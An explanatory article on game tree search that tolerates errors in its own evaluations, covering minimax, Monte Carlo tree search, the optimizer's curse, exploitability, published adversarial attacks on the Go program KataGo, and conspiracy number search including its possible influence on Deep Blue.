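# Tree search that allows for errors in its own evaluations

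## How does a search program choose a move, and how does a wrong evaluation mislead it?

Game tree search is the standard way for a computer to play chess, Go and similar games. The program builds a tree of possible continuations, with the current position at the root and a branch for each move it considers, and works out which move at the root leads to the best result. It can almost never follow the branches to the end of the game, because chess has about 10^47 positions and Go about 10^170. Instead, it stops at positions called leaves, where an evaluator estimates which player stands better. Plaat (2026) traces this design to Claude Shannon and Alan Turing in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs.

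For decades programmers wrote evaluators by hand. A typical chess evaluator was a weighted sum of material, mobility, king safety and control of the centre. Today the evaluator is usually a neural network. When a language model searches over lines of reasoning, the evaluator is a second model that grades partial answers. All of these evaluators make mistakes, and an opponent who knows which positions an evaluator misjudges can steer the game towards them. Researchers have proposed many ways to make search tolerate such errors. It is easier to tell whether these methods improve a program's results against ordinary opponents than whether they make it harder to exploit or only change which exploit works.

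### Minimax

A program needs a rule, called the backup, for combining leaf scores into values for the positions above them. The oldest backup rule is minimax, which assumes that both sides choose well. A position takes the highest value among its successors when the program is to move, and the lowest when the opponent is to move. Plaat works through a small tree in which the program has three moves and the opponent has three replies to each.

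| Move | Leaf scores after the three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

The program plays B, and the root has value 2.

Suppose the evaluator makes one mistake, scoring the leaf worth 1 under C as 6. The replies to C are then scored 6, 6 and 5, so C appears to guarantee 5. The program plays C, and an opponent who judges that leaf correctly chooses it, leaving the program with 1. A much bigger mistake elsewhere may not change the program's move. If the evaluator scored the 6 under A as 60, the program would still play B, because the opponent would never choose that reply.

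Practical programs speed up minimax with alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the root's value. In the best case, this cuts the number of leaves to roughly its square root. Alpha-beta returns the same value as minimax, so it makes the same mistakes.

Searching deeper usually improves play, but it isn't guaranteed to. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013), a reissue of a 1985 paper, discusses a large class of trees and evaluators for which deeper search makes decisions increasingly random, as long as the search stops before the end of the game. This happened in a game called board splitting even with a reasonably accurate evaluator, but a new evaluator fitted to the structure of the game's tree eliminated the problem. Plaat attributes such "search pathology" to repeatedly taking maxima, which tends to enlarge errors in the leaf scores, and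 adds that the pathology is infrequent in practice.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) in 2006. It grows the search tree one leaf at a time, most often along moves that look promising. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and KataGo, a similar open-source Go program, both use MCTS. Each has a neural network with two outputs. The value output estimates the chance of winning from a position. It is usually called the value network, even when it shares most of its parts with the other output. The policy prior gives each legal move a probability, as a first guess at which moves are worth examining.

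Each pass, or visit, starts at the root and descends the tree. At every position the program picks the move with the highest PUCT score, a rule that *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) credits to Rosin in 2011, with later refinements by Silver and colleagues. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, gives a form equivalent to

$$\text{score}_m = q_m + k\,p_m\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{1+n_m}$$

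Here q is the average value found so far beneath move m, p is the move's prior and n is the number of visits it has had. T counts the visits to all moves from the same position, and k is a constant, 1.1 in KataGo, that sets how much weight the second term gets. Take three moves after 100 visits, with values between 0 for a loss and 1 for a win:

| Move | Average value | Prior | Visits | Second term | PUCT score |
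|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.60 | 80 | 0.081 | 0.631 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.38 | 19 | 0.209 | 0.709 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.110 | 0.560 |

The program visits B next. B has a lower average than A, but its prior is high and the program has visited it far less often.

When the descent reaches the edge of the tree, the program adds one new position there (expansion) and scores it with the value network (evaluation). Early versions of MCTS had no value network and instead played random moves to the end of the game. The program then passes the new score v back up the path to the root (backup). As *AlphaViT* (2024) describes it, each move on the path stores a visit count N and a running total W. The program adds 1 to N and v to W, and takes W/N as the new average. For example, a move with four visits and an average of 0.60 drops to 0.50 if the fifth leaf scores 0.10. On a scale from −1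 to +1, the score changes sign at every level because what is good for one side is bad for the other.

When its time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average. A high average may come from only a few leaves, whereas a high visit count normally means that the move kept looking good as the search evaluated more leaves.

Over a few visits, averaging evaluations reduces the effect of a wrong one more than taking the maximum does. But PUCT directs later visits to whichever move looks best for the side to move, so the average moves towards the minimax value as the search continues. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT, an older selection rule without a prior, eventually converges to that value, but their proof doesn't guarantee that a program will get close to it within a few thousand visits.

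The two outputs of the network can fail in different ways. If the value network overrates a position, the high score attracts visits, which add new leaves that may expose the mistake. If it underrates one, the search visits other positions and the mistake goes uncorrected. Wu noticed during KataGo's training that a good move could get a poor first score, receive no further search and stay undiscovered. During training, he therefore forced a minimum number of visits, the square root of 2 × prior × total visits, on every root move that had received any. For a prior of 0.02 in a search of 600 visits, the minimum is about five. A low prior alone can also hide a move. If C in the table were the opponent's one winning reply, a single visit in a hundred might not be enough to reveal it.

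### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the move with the highest score favours overestimates, even when the evaluator has no bias. Suppose ten moves each have a true value of 0.50, and the evaluator scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.10. The highest of ten such scores lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen move scores about 0.65 on average, although its true value is 0.50. With thirty moves, the average rises to about 0.70.

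Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, where people rank projects by estimated value and then find that the one they chose is worth less than estimated. The shortfall shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than the paper first reported. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures for a simulated choice among three options. When all three are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With a gap of one standard deviation between neighbouring true values, the shortfall is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22), and with a gap of three it is 0.07.

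In the ten-move example, the program is too optimistic about the move it chooses, but it loses nothing because all the moves are equally good. It does lose when errors make a worse move look best. In Smith and Winkler's simulation, the decision-maker picks the best option only 73 per cent of the time when the gap between options is one standard deviation.

If the opponent has ten replies to each of the ten moves, all truly worth 0.50 and with the same errors as before, taking the minimum over replies lowers the value of a typical move to about 0.35. Taking the maximum over moves then raises the root value to about 0.43, so it is now too low. The selection effect is still present, because the program has picked the move whose replies happened to avoid the worst underestimates.

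### Noise, bias and the errors an opponent looks for

All of this assumed independent errors, and those are the ones that more search can cure. Write the score of a leaf as its true value plus a bias b, shared by every leaf of a certain type, plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The average over n such leaves has an error of b on average, with a spread of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If σ is 0.10, averaging a hundred leaves reduces the spread to 0.01. The errors cancel less cleanly in MCTS, because positions that score high early get more visits later. Averaging reduces the noise only if the noise differs from leaf to leaf. A network normally gives the same position the same score every time, so evaluating that position again doesn't help.

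Averaging more leaves does not reduce the bias b. If a network overrates every position with a certain formation of stones by 0.10, and the formation stays on the board throughout the search, the average will be 0.10 too high whether it covers ten leaves or ten thousand. More search also makes the estimate look more accurate than it is, because the scores agree so closely.

Opponents can also seek out an evaluator's errors. If an evaluator is badly wrong on one position in a million, the program may play for years without harm against opponents who don't know about the error, but one who does can aim for that position in every game. The one-in-a-million rate then no longer applies, because it was measured in games between other players. Extra search helps only if the tree reaches past the misjudged position to a point where the loss is visible, such as the end of the game, where the rules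 determine the score.

A similar problem arises without an opponent. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that predicts the effect of a treatment and passes the usual checks for accuracy, stability, calibration and random assignment of the data. Yet the treatment with the highest predicted benefit achieves nothing, because optimising moves the choice to a region where data are sparse and the model is wrong. The example is stylised, but the paper argues that ordinary linear regression can behave like this with many variables.

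Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome itself, as in a backgammon position that depends on the next dice roll, and more training data will not remove it. A value network normally outputs a single number that doesn't distinguish between the two. A score of 0.50 can mean that the position is balanced, or that the network had no similar positions in its training data and output 0.50 anyway.

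The number can also be wrong even when it indicates a near-certain win. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an attacker against their own version of AlphaZero in Go. The attacker played on until the board was almost full, and then both sides passed, which ends the game. The attacker won, although AlphaZero's network had predicted an AlphaZero win until the end. The network gave passing a very low prior, so the search hardly examined it until late, and then the value network scored it at 1.0, a certain win. In one instance further search lowered the value to 0.23, but by then the pass had so many visits that AlphaZero chose it anyway. When AlphaZero was given more visits per move, the attacker took longer to train but still found the exploit.

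The attacker won only under computer scoring, which leaves dead stones on the board. Human players would have removed them and counted a win for AlphaZero. Some later attacks on superhuman Go programs do not depend on this difference in scoring.

### Exploitability

The usual measure of this weakness is exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins what the other loses, let v\* be the value of the game for player i, meaning what i obtains if both sides play perfectly. Fix i's way of playing, π, and let b(π) be the best response, the opponent that does the most damage to it. The player then falls short of perfect play by

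$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i))$$

and exploitability is the average of this shortfall over the two seats:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \frac{\delta_1(\pi_1) + \delta_2(\pi_2)}{2}$$

The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. A player who always plays rock loses 1 per round to paper, so their exploitability is 1. A player who chooses at random has an exploitability of 0 but only breaks even against a player who always plays rock.

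Results against ordinary opponents can therefore greatly understate how exploitable a program is. Timbers and colleagues matched a near-perfect player of Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, against a weak learned agent. The near-perfect player won only 30 per cent as much as a best response, the strategy that wins the most against that particular agent, would have won.

Computing exploitability doesn't require solving the game, because the two players' game values are equal and opposite and cancel in the sum. It does require finding the best response, and an exact calculation has to traverse the whole tree, which is feasible for Leduc poker but not for Go. When the tree is too large, researchers train an attacker instead. Its winnings give a lower bound, because no attacker can win more than the best response would. The bound may be loose. In a restricted form of two-player Texas hold'em,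 the attacker trained by Timbers and colleagues won only 69 per cent of the most that could be won from an opponent that always calls.

We can conclude even less from a failed attack. Timbers and colleagues used the same method and found no exploit against their chess version of AlphaZero after its first 100,000 batches of training, although that program could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. They blame a lack of signal, since the attacker never won at the start and so had nothing to learn from.

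A further difficulty in chess and Go is that exploitability is close to all or nothing. By the formula, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance by how much training the attacker needs. This measure separates the two programs, but it depends on the attacker as well as on the program under attack.

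## What do the defeats of superhuman Go programs show about the limits of ordinary search?

The best evidence on how far search protects a program from its evaluator's errors comes from attacks on KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that loses to human amateurs but wins more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. KataGo's strength is well established. Timbers and colleagues had already beaten their version of AlphaZero, but its strength was uncertain because nobody had tested it against human players.

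### Training an attacker against a frozen program

The attacker can only make legal moves. It can run KataGo's network on any position but can't read the network's weights, and KataGo does not learn during the attack. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access.

Wang and colleagues had to show that their attacker beat KataGo by exploiting its mistakes, not by being a better Go program. They therefore tracked how much compute they used and checked whether amateurs, who lose to KataGo, could beat the attacker.

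KataGo learned by playing against itself. The attacker instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game, a procedure that Wang and colleagues call victim-play. In ordinary MCTS, a program uses its own network to choose moves for both sides. The attacker's search instead draws KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy prior, so the tree contains what KataGo is likely to play rather than what a good player would play. This treats KataGo as a player that doesn't search. A more exact version runs KataGo's full search at each position where it is KataGo's turn, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits in each KataGo search.

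The attacker's network needs about a fiftieth as much arithmetic per position as the KataGo network it attacked, and it started from random weights. Against full-strength KataGo it would have lost nearly every game and had little to learn from, the problem Timbers and colleagues had in chess. Wang and colleagues avoided this by starting with early, weak versions of KataGo and moving to a later version each time the attacker won more than half its games. The network also learned from lost games, because KataGo's training method includes side tasks such as predicting who will own each point on the board.

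### The pass attack

The first attacker took 20.4 GPU-days to train, or 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search. The attacker secures one corner and leaves stones scattered through the area that KataGo controls. As in the attack on AlphaZero, both sides then pass and the attacker wins under computer scoring, because KataGo gets no points for regions that still contain the attacker's stones.

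Some people objected that KataGo was only passing when a sensible human would. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, and that it lost under rules it had trained on.

Even a little search weakens this attack. When KataGo used eight visits per move, the attacker won only 15 per cent of games, though it won 88 per cent if it simulated KataGo's search exactly. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass until passing made no difference to the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. The patch can also hurt KataGo, because some positions contain a local standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones, and a program that cannot pass sometimes has to move first.

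### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched KataGo. Once the attacker could beat KataGo's network without search, they increased KataGo's search in steps from one visit per move to 131,072. The attacker learned a different exploit, which also works against KataGo without the patch and does not depend on the scoring rules.

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty. In the cyclic attack, the attacker builds a group in an area where KataGo is strong and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties one by one. KataGo has time to save the ring, or to capture the group inside it, but plays elsewhere. It typically predicts a win until a move or so before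 the attacker captures the ring.

This attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. KataGo's searches during the training games used most of that compute, and the attacker trained on less than 2 per cent as many games as KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's compute, won 94 per cent of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

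Finding the flaw took a lot of computation, but a human expert can exploit it without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, did so after learning the attack from the game records, and won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The same plan works against several other Go programs. People had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it in this way.

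### What more search achieves

Wang and colleagues tested the finished attacker against the unpatched KataGo with increasing amounts of search. The last column gives 95 per cent confidence intervals based on the number of games played.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
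| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

Search does help, because the fall from 97.3 per cent is too large to be chance, although the difference of five games between the last two rows could be. KataGo might have done slightly better if Wang and colleagues had not run the two largest searches on 10 and 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits.

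By their estimate, this KataGo network is superhuman beyond about 128 visits per move. With ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost most of the games.

Extra search helps KataGo far more against ordinary opponents than against the attacker. Wang and colleagues estimate that a 50-fold increase, from 1,600 visits to 80,000, adds about 834 points to an older KataGo network's Elo rating. A player with that advantage should win about 99 games in 100. Against the attacker, a 2,400-fold increase, from 4,096 visits to ten million, raised KataGo's share of wins from 3 per cent to 28 per cent. That is a gain of about 460 Elo points, or roughly 40 for each doubling of search, compared with nearly 150 in ordinary play.

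In some positions, even a very large search fails to find the correct move. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' companion website, gives positions from five games that KataGo lost with a million visits per move. KataGo still missed the correct move when the researchers had it search those positions with a billion visits.

The shared bias described earlier explains much of this, because the value network tends to score the position as a win for KataGo as long as the ring is on the board. The search has to reach leaves at or near the capture, and each additional move of depth is expensive. If two moves are worth considering in every position, ten times as many visits extend a complete search by only about three moves, since

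$$\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$$

The attacker can much more easily increase the search depth needed to see a threat. In a game that *Adversarial policies in Go* analyses, a later cyclic attacker connects its surrounding stones so that they have more liberties. The researchers think this may force KataGo to look further ahead to see the danger in time to escape.

The attacker needs little search of its own and did best with 128 to 600 visits per move. It also kept winning when it assumed that KataGo would simply play moves from its policy prior. This suggests that in the positions that matter, KataGo's search often doesn't change the move its network favors.

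### Why the network misjudges rings

David Wu, KataGo's developer, offered an explanation in a discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, a post on the forum LessWrong. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. A simple way for such a network to count liberties is to pass a running total along the stones of a group, adding new liberties on the way. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can travel round and include the same liberties two or three times, so the group appears much safer than it is.

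Wu had good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. When he edited positions to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement went away. He was more than 70 per cent confident that his account was broadly right.

A network could learn a more complicated method that handles rings, but self-play rarely rewards this. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in less than 0.1 per cent of games. Among top professionals, a notable case comes up only once every few years. After KataGo's training run began using positions with rings to start a few tenths of a per cent of its games, the network's predictions in many such positions changed dramatically within two months.

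The convolutional part of this explanation now looks weaker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a professional-level Go program with a vision transformer, an architecture that lets distant points exchange information directly, but it also lost to cyclic attacks. They suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against a copy of itself is unlikely to explore positions that both sides evaluate wrongly.

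In a later comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these newer attacks, Wu emphasized the lack of data more. Rings differ in size, in how many liberties they have, and in whether the group inside is alive or dead. Self-play covers ordinary fights between large groups fairly well, but what the network learns from them doesn't seem to carry over to rings. Any one attacker probably finds only one or two of the many weaknesses.

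### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found an exploit that involves no ring. They trained an attacker against KataGo's strongest network from December 2023. Training it took 6 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move.

The attacker leaves groups inside KataGo's territory that are dead, meaning that KataGo can capture them if it plays correctly. KataGo then makes a pointless move that lets the attacker capture two stones. Normally KataGo could take one stone back immediately, but here that would recreate an earlier whole-board position, which the positional superko rule forbids. The attacker uses the extra move to make its dead group safe and takes a large area from KataGo.

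Wu describes this as a blind spot of two or three moves in both the policy prior and the value network. When he changed the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same, even though the rule decides the outcome. The rule almost never changes which move is right, and similar shapes often occur in real games where the gift is harmless. Wu's best guess is that the network generalised from those harmless cases.

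Wu says search corrects this mistake more easily than the misjudgement of rings because the whole sequence is so short. Tseng and colleagues found that the gift attacker's win rate falls more than the cyclic attackers' as KataGo searches more. Pelrine carried out the gift attack by hand when KataGo used a single visit per move. At 256 and 512 visits, Pelrine could still set up the right positions, but KataGo did not offer the gift.

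Such a short mistake probably survives 512 visits because the attacker's best reply has a low prior and so gets few of them. *Adversarial policies in Go* suggests that the trained attacker also balances the value of moves elsewhere on the board, so that KataGo offers the gift without searching the area around it closely enough to see the consequences.

How well search repairs an error therefore seems to depend on how many moves ahead it must look to see the loss. A bad pass can end the game at once, so a few visits may be enough to expose it. With the gift, the loss appears after two or three moves. With a ring, it may take many more, and the attacker has some control over how many.

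### Current KataGo networks

KataGo has trained on ring positions since December 2022, but retrained attackers have continued to beat it with rings. *Beyond the Board* reports that one attacker won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker against a network from May 2024, and it won 56 per cent at 65,536 visits. The two attackers were different, so the higher figure doesn't mean the newer network is weaker.

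The win rates from 2024 may not hold for KataGo's newer networks. In April 2026, KataGo's training site announced a new, larger and very strong network, and by September the project was training transformer models.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin had a two-stone handicap, so the result is mainly evidence of how large KataGo's lead over the best humans is, and little evidence of whether KataGo still misjudges rings. Greater strength alone is a poor reason to think that it doesn't, since KataGo was already far stronger than any human when the cyclic attack first beat it. The change of architecture is not a much better reason, since the transformer program trained by Tseng and colleagues had the same weakness.

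## How many evaluations must be wrong before the decision changes?

A program can count how many of its leaf scores would have to be wrong for its decision to be a mistake, even though it can't identify which ones are wrong. If the count is one, a single misjudged position may lose the game. David McAllester introduced a count of this kind, the conspiracy number, in *Conspiracy Numbers for Min-Max Search* (1988), along with a search that grows the tree to raise the count. The leaves whose scores would have to change are called conspirators.

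### The recursion

The conspiracy number of a value v is the smallest number of leaf scores that must change for the root to take the value v. It is 0 for the root's current value. A changed leaf may take any score, so the conspiracy number doesn't measure how large the changes are.

Vu, Ishitobi and colleagues (2016), in *Using Conspiracy Numbers for Improving Move Selection in Minimax Game-Tree Search*, give the recursion in full. Call a position a max node if the program is to move there and a min node if the opponent is. The cost of raising a position N to v is

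$$U_v(N)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } N \text{ already has value } v \text{ or more}\\[2pt] 1 & \text{if } N \text{ is a leaf with a lower score}\\[2pt] \min_c U_v(c) & \text{if } N \text{ is a max node with a lower value}\\[2pt] \sum_c U_v(c) & \text{if } N \text{ is a min node with a lower value}\end{cases}$$

where c runs over the positions one move further on. At a max node, one better move is enough to raise the value, so only the cheapest counts. At a min node, the opponent would choose any reply that still scored below v, so every such reply has to rise and the costs add up. To lower a position, swap the two rules: a max node takes the sum, because every good move has to fail, and a min node takes the minimum.

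If the game is over at a leaf, the rules fix its score. Changing it then costs infinity, because it cannot be wrong.

Suppose the program can play A or B. The opponent's replies to A are scored 5 and 6, and the replies to B are scored 3 and 4. A is worth min(5, 6) = 5 and B is worth min(3, 4) = 3, so the program plays A. Changing one leaf score can reverse this choice, because if either reply to A drops to 2, A is worth 2 and B is better.

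The program now searches one move deeper beneath A. The leaf that scored 5 becomes a position where the program has three moves, scored 5, 5 and 4. The leaf that scored 6 becomes a position where it has two moves, scored 6 and 5. A is worth min(max(5, 5, 4), max(6, 5)), which is still 5, but changing a single score can no longer reverse the choice. If the 6 turns out to be a 2, for example, the program can still choose the 5 beside it. For A to drop below B, both of those leaves must fall, or all three in the other position. The choice also reverses if both leaves under B rise above 5, so at least two scores must change.

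The recursion gives these conspiracy numbers for the root:

| Value of the root | Before the deeper search | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 2 | 3 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 (current value) | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 or more | 2 | 2 |

The extra layer made the root's value harder to lower but no harder to raise, an asymmetry that Vu and colleagues point out. With a layer of its own moves, the program can choose another if one turns out worse than expected. A layer of the opponent's replies instead adds ways to prevent an unexpectedly good result.

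The recursion assumes that no position appears in two branches. In chess and Go, different move orders often lead to the same position. The sum then counts one leaf twice, so the true number of conspirators can be smaller than the recursion gives.

### The value of the root and the chosen move

After the deeper search, changing the value of one leaf can still raise the root from 5 to 6, but the program would play A either way. The conspiracy number of a particular root value can therefore be the wrong thing to count when choosing a move.

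It can mislead in the other direction too. If A were worth 5 and B 4.9, a small drop in A's score would make the program switch to B but barely change the root's value. If those scores were otherwise right, the switch would lose almost no value.

Ulf Lorenz and colleagues at the University of Paderborn therefore counted the leaf evaluations that must change for the program to choose a different move. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Conspiracy Number Search* calls this count the extended conspiracy number. In the example, it rises from one to two.

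Suppose this version of the count is k, so changing fewer than k leaf scores can't change the move. If fewer than k scores are wrong, correcting them all would leave the move the same, so the program has chosen the move it would have chosen with a perfect evaluator at the same leaves. This result holds however large the errors are, and the program doesn't need to know which scores are wrong. But it does require a limit on how many are wrong, which can't be determined from the tree alone.

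### Growing the tree to raise the count

Conspiracy number search, as Vu and colleagues describe it, has two settings. A threshold T says how many conspirators make a value unlikely, and a width W says how narrow the range of remaining values must be before the search can stop. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It finds the range of root values that need no more than T conspirators.
2. If the range is no wider than W, it stops.
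3. Otherwise it picks the highest or lowest value in the range, whichever has the larger conspiracy number, and tries to rule it out.
4. It expands one of the leaves that could bring that value about, scores the new leaves and recalculates the counts.

In the original tree, with whole-number scores and T set to 1, the values 3 to 6 each need at most one conspirator, so all four are still possible. If the program tries to rule out 3, it expands both replies to A, because either could bring the root down to 3. In the resulting tree, the deeper one above, 3 and 4 each need two conspirators, so only 5 and 6 are still possible.

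To rule out 6, the program has to expand the three leaves scored 5, 5 and 4, because raising any one of them to 6 would raise the root to 6. If each has at least two opposing replies below 6, and the values above them do not change, then 6 also needs two conspirators. Only 5 is left, so the search stops. It has expanded five leaves, none of them under B.

In a real game the new scores often differ from the old ones, so the program continues with a new root value and a new range.

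The trees tend to be deep and narrow because the program expands only leaves that could bring about the value it is trying to rule out. When a line has several good alternatives, several evaluations would soon have to change to overturn it, so the search stops expanding it. The search continues along a line that depends on a single good move, because one change could still overturn it. For example, if the leaf scored 6 had led to moves scored 6 and 1 instead of 6 and 5, the move scored 1 would have been no use as a fallback. One change would still have brought A down, so the search would have had to continue beneath the 6. The program therefore follows forced sequences a long way without any chess-specific instruction to do so. According to the summary of McAllester's paper, the procedure also gradually rules out bad moves near the root.

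Alpha-beta pruning does nearly the opposite to save time. Searching the deeper tree from left to right, it scores 5, 5 and 4, which shows that A is worth at most 5. It then scores the 6 and skips the 5 that could replace it, because the opponent would not choose the reply that leads to the 6, whatever the program's other move there is worth. Under B it scores the 3 and skips the 4, since B is already worse than A. It finds the right move after scoring five of the seven leaves, but the choice of A now depends on the 6 being at least roughly right. It would have to score all seven to show that the decision survives any one wrong leaf.

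Alpha-beta finds the minimax value with little search because it keeps only one sufficient reason for each conclusion, so in any version of it a single wrong leaf evaluation can cause a wrong decision. Conspiracy number search uses extra search to find second reasons. In practice, this is better than alpha-beta only if the second reasons improve decisions more than the extra depth that alpha-beta could reach with the same effort.

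### Schaeffer's chess experiments

Jonathan Schaeffer tested the search in chess and published an analysis, *Conspiracy Numbers*, in 1990. Vu and colleagues cite it when they say that the search was not very successful. Several other papers between 1989 and 1994 identified drawbacks and proposed improvements, but few people adopted the search. The Chessprogramming wiki lists only one chess program, Arachne, that used it in its original form.

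One problem is the number of possible scores, because the program stores a conspiracy number at every position in the tree for every value the root might take. Chess programs commonly score positions in hundredths of a pawn, so a range of ten pawns either way contains about 2,000 values. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, such fine scores are necessary for good positional play but make the search inefficient and unstable. In a quiet position many moves differ by only a few hundredths, so the program could spend its time on changes in the root value that hardly matter. Rounding the scores would reduce the storage and computation, but the program would lose the small differences that decide quiet positions.

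Scoring a leaf also took a lot of computation. A chess program can't sensibly evaluate a position in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so it first plays out the captures in a short extra search, called quiescence search. Alpha-beta supplies limits that let the program stop this extra search as soon as the result can't matter, but early versions of conspiracy number search had no such limits.

Both problems concern computing time, and neither refutes the idea that a decision with more independent support is safer. But a program has a fixed time per move, so a method that spends much longer on each leaf examines fewer leaves. It has to choose them well enough to more than make up for the smaller number.

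### Alpha-beta-conspiracy search

*Alpha-Beta-Conspiracy Search* (McAllester and Yuret, 2002) reduces the computation required by doing without the full list of values. The work had circulated as an internal report since 1993, and the editor of the journal that republished it described it as familiar mainly to insiders.

The method needs only two counts. Let V be the root's value and δ a margin chosen in advance. The definition, which the Chessprogramming wiki's *Conspiracy Numbers* reproduces, is

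$$C_<=\text{leaves needed to lower the root to } V-\delta$$

$$C_>=\text{leaves needed to raise the root to } V+\delta$$

With δ = 2 in the worked example, C< is 1 before the deeper search and 2 after it, while C> is 2 throughout. The margin keeps the program from working on changes too small to matter, which helps when scores are finely graded.

Alpha-beta-conspiracy search doesn't have to keep a whole tree in memory and recalculate these numbers. It works like ordinary alpha-beta but gives each position two depths instead of one. A search establishes the root's value with two plans. The program's plan, with an answer to every reply, gives a lower bound, and the opponent's plan gives an upper bound. The search uses two depths because these bounds can fail in different places.

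Chess programmers had long known that forced moves should be searched more deeply. McAllester and Yuret observed that only one side's forced moves matter for each limit. If the program has three good moves at a point in its plan, the lower limit still holds if one of them fails. If it has only one, the lower limit depends on that move, and the program should search further along the line. Whether the opponent's replies were forced doesn't affect this limit, because the plan has to answer all of them anyway. For the upper limit, the roles are reversed. A line can therefore be deep enough to establish one limit but not the other.

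McAllester and Yuret derive the method from conspiracy numbers and support its structure with two theorems. Vu and colleagues say it takes less computation than conspiracy number search, but they knew of little further work that analyzed or used it.

### Did conspiracy numbers influence Deep Blue?

McAllester has said that conspiracy numbers and alpha-beta-conspiracy search influenced the design of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The machine's builders give this some support in a footnote to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), where they write that McAllester and Yuret had suggested calculating depth separately for the two sides, "though not in the context of a credit system". They don't say they took the idea from them, and they don't cite McAllester's 1988 paper.

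The two designs are alike. Deep Blue searched forcing lines more deeply by awarding credit for forced moves, which score better than every alternative by more than a set threshold. Credit came in quarters of a ply, where a ply is one move by one side. Once a side had accumulated two plies of credit, it could use any excess to search further. A credit of 2.5 added one ply to the search and a credit of 3.25 added two. The other side then gave up the same amount.

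Campbell and colleagues kept two accounts for a practical reason. Along the line of best play, each side may have few good moves, so both earn credit at every turn. If they shared an account, the extensions would follow one another so quickly that the search might never finish. McAllester and Yuret separated the depths because each side's plan supports a different limit on the root's value.

We can't tell from the dates who influenced whom. Campbell and colleagues built the credit system for Deep Thought 2, Deep Blue's predecessor, which competed from 1991 to 1995. The report by McAllester and Yuret dates from 1993. The evidence is consistent with some influence from alpha-beta-conspiracy search, but it does not show that conspiracy numbers shaped Deep Blue, which never counted conspirators.

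Deep Blue did make the same trade between breadth and selective depth. Campbell and colleagues estimate that its extensions reduced the depth of its full search by about two plies. In three minutes it examined every line to about 12 plies on average, and they estimated that some lines reached 40 plies in test positions. The extensions were partly meant to make Deep Blue less vulnerable to errors in its evaluator. Its victory over Kasparov is weak evidence that they did so, because Campbell and colleagues also credit its speed and its evaluator, which recognised about 8,000 patterns.

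### Controlled conspiracy number search

Lorenz, Rottmann and colleagues (1995), the Paderborn group, kept the count but changed how the program meets it. The program sets a target at the root and passes demands down the tree, using the recursion as a guide to dividing them. Suppose A must not fall below 3 unless at least two leaves change. The opponent will look for the weakest reply, so every reply to A must meet the full demand of two. Where the program is to move, it can share the demand between moves, for instance by finding two that each need one change.

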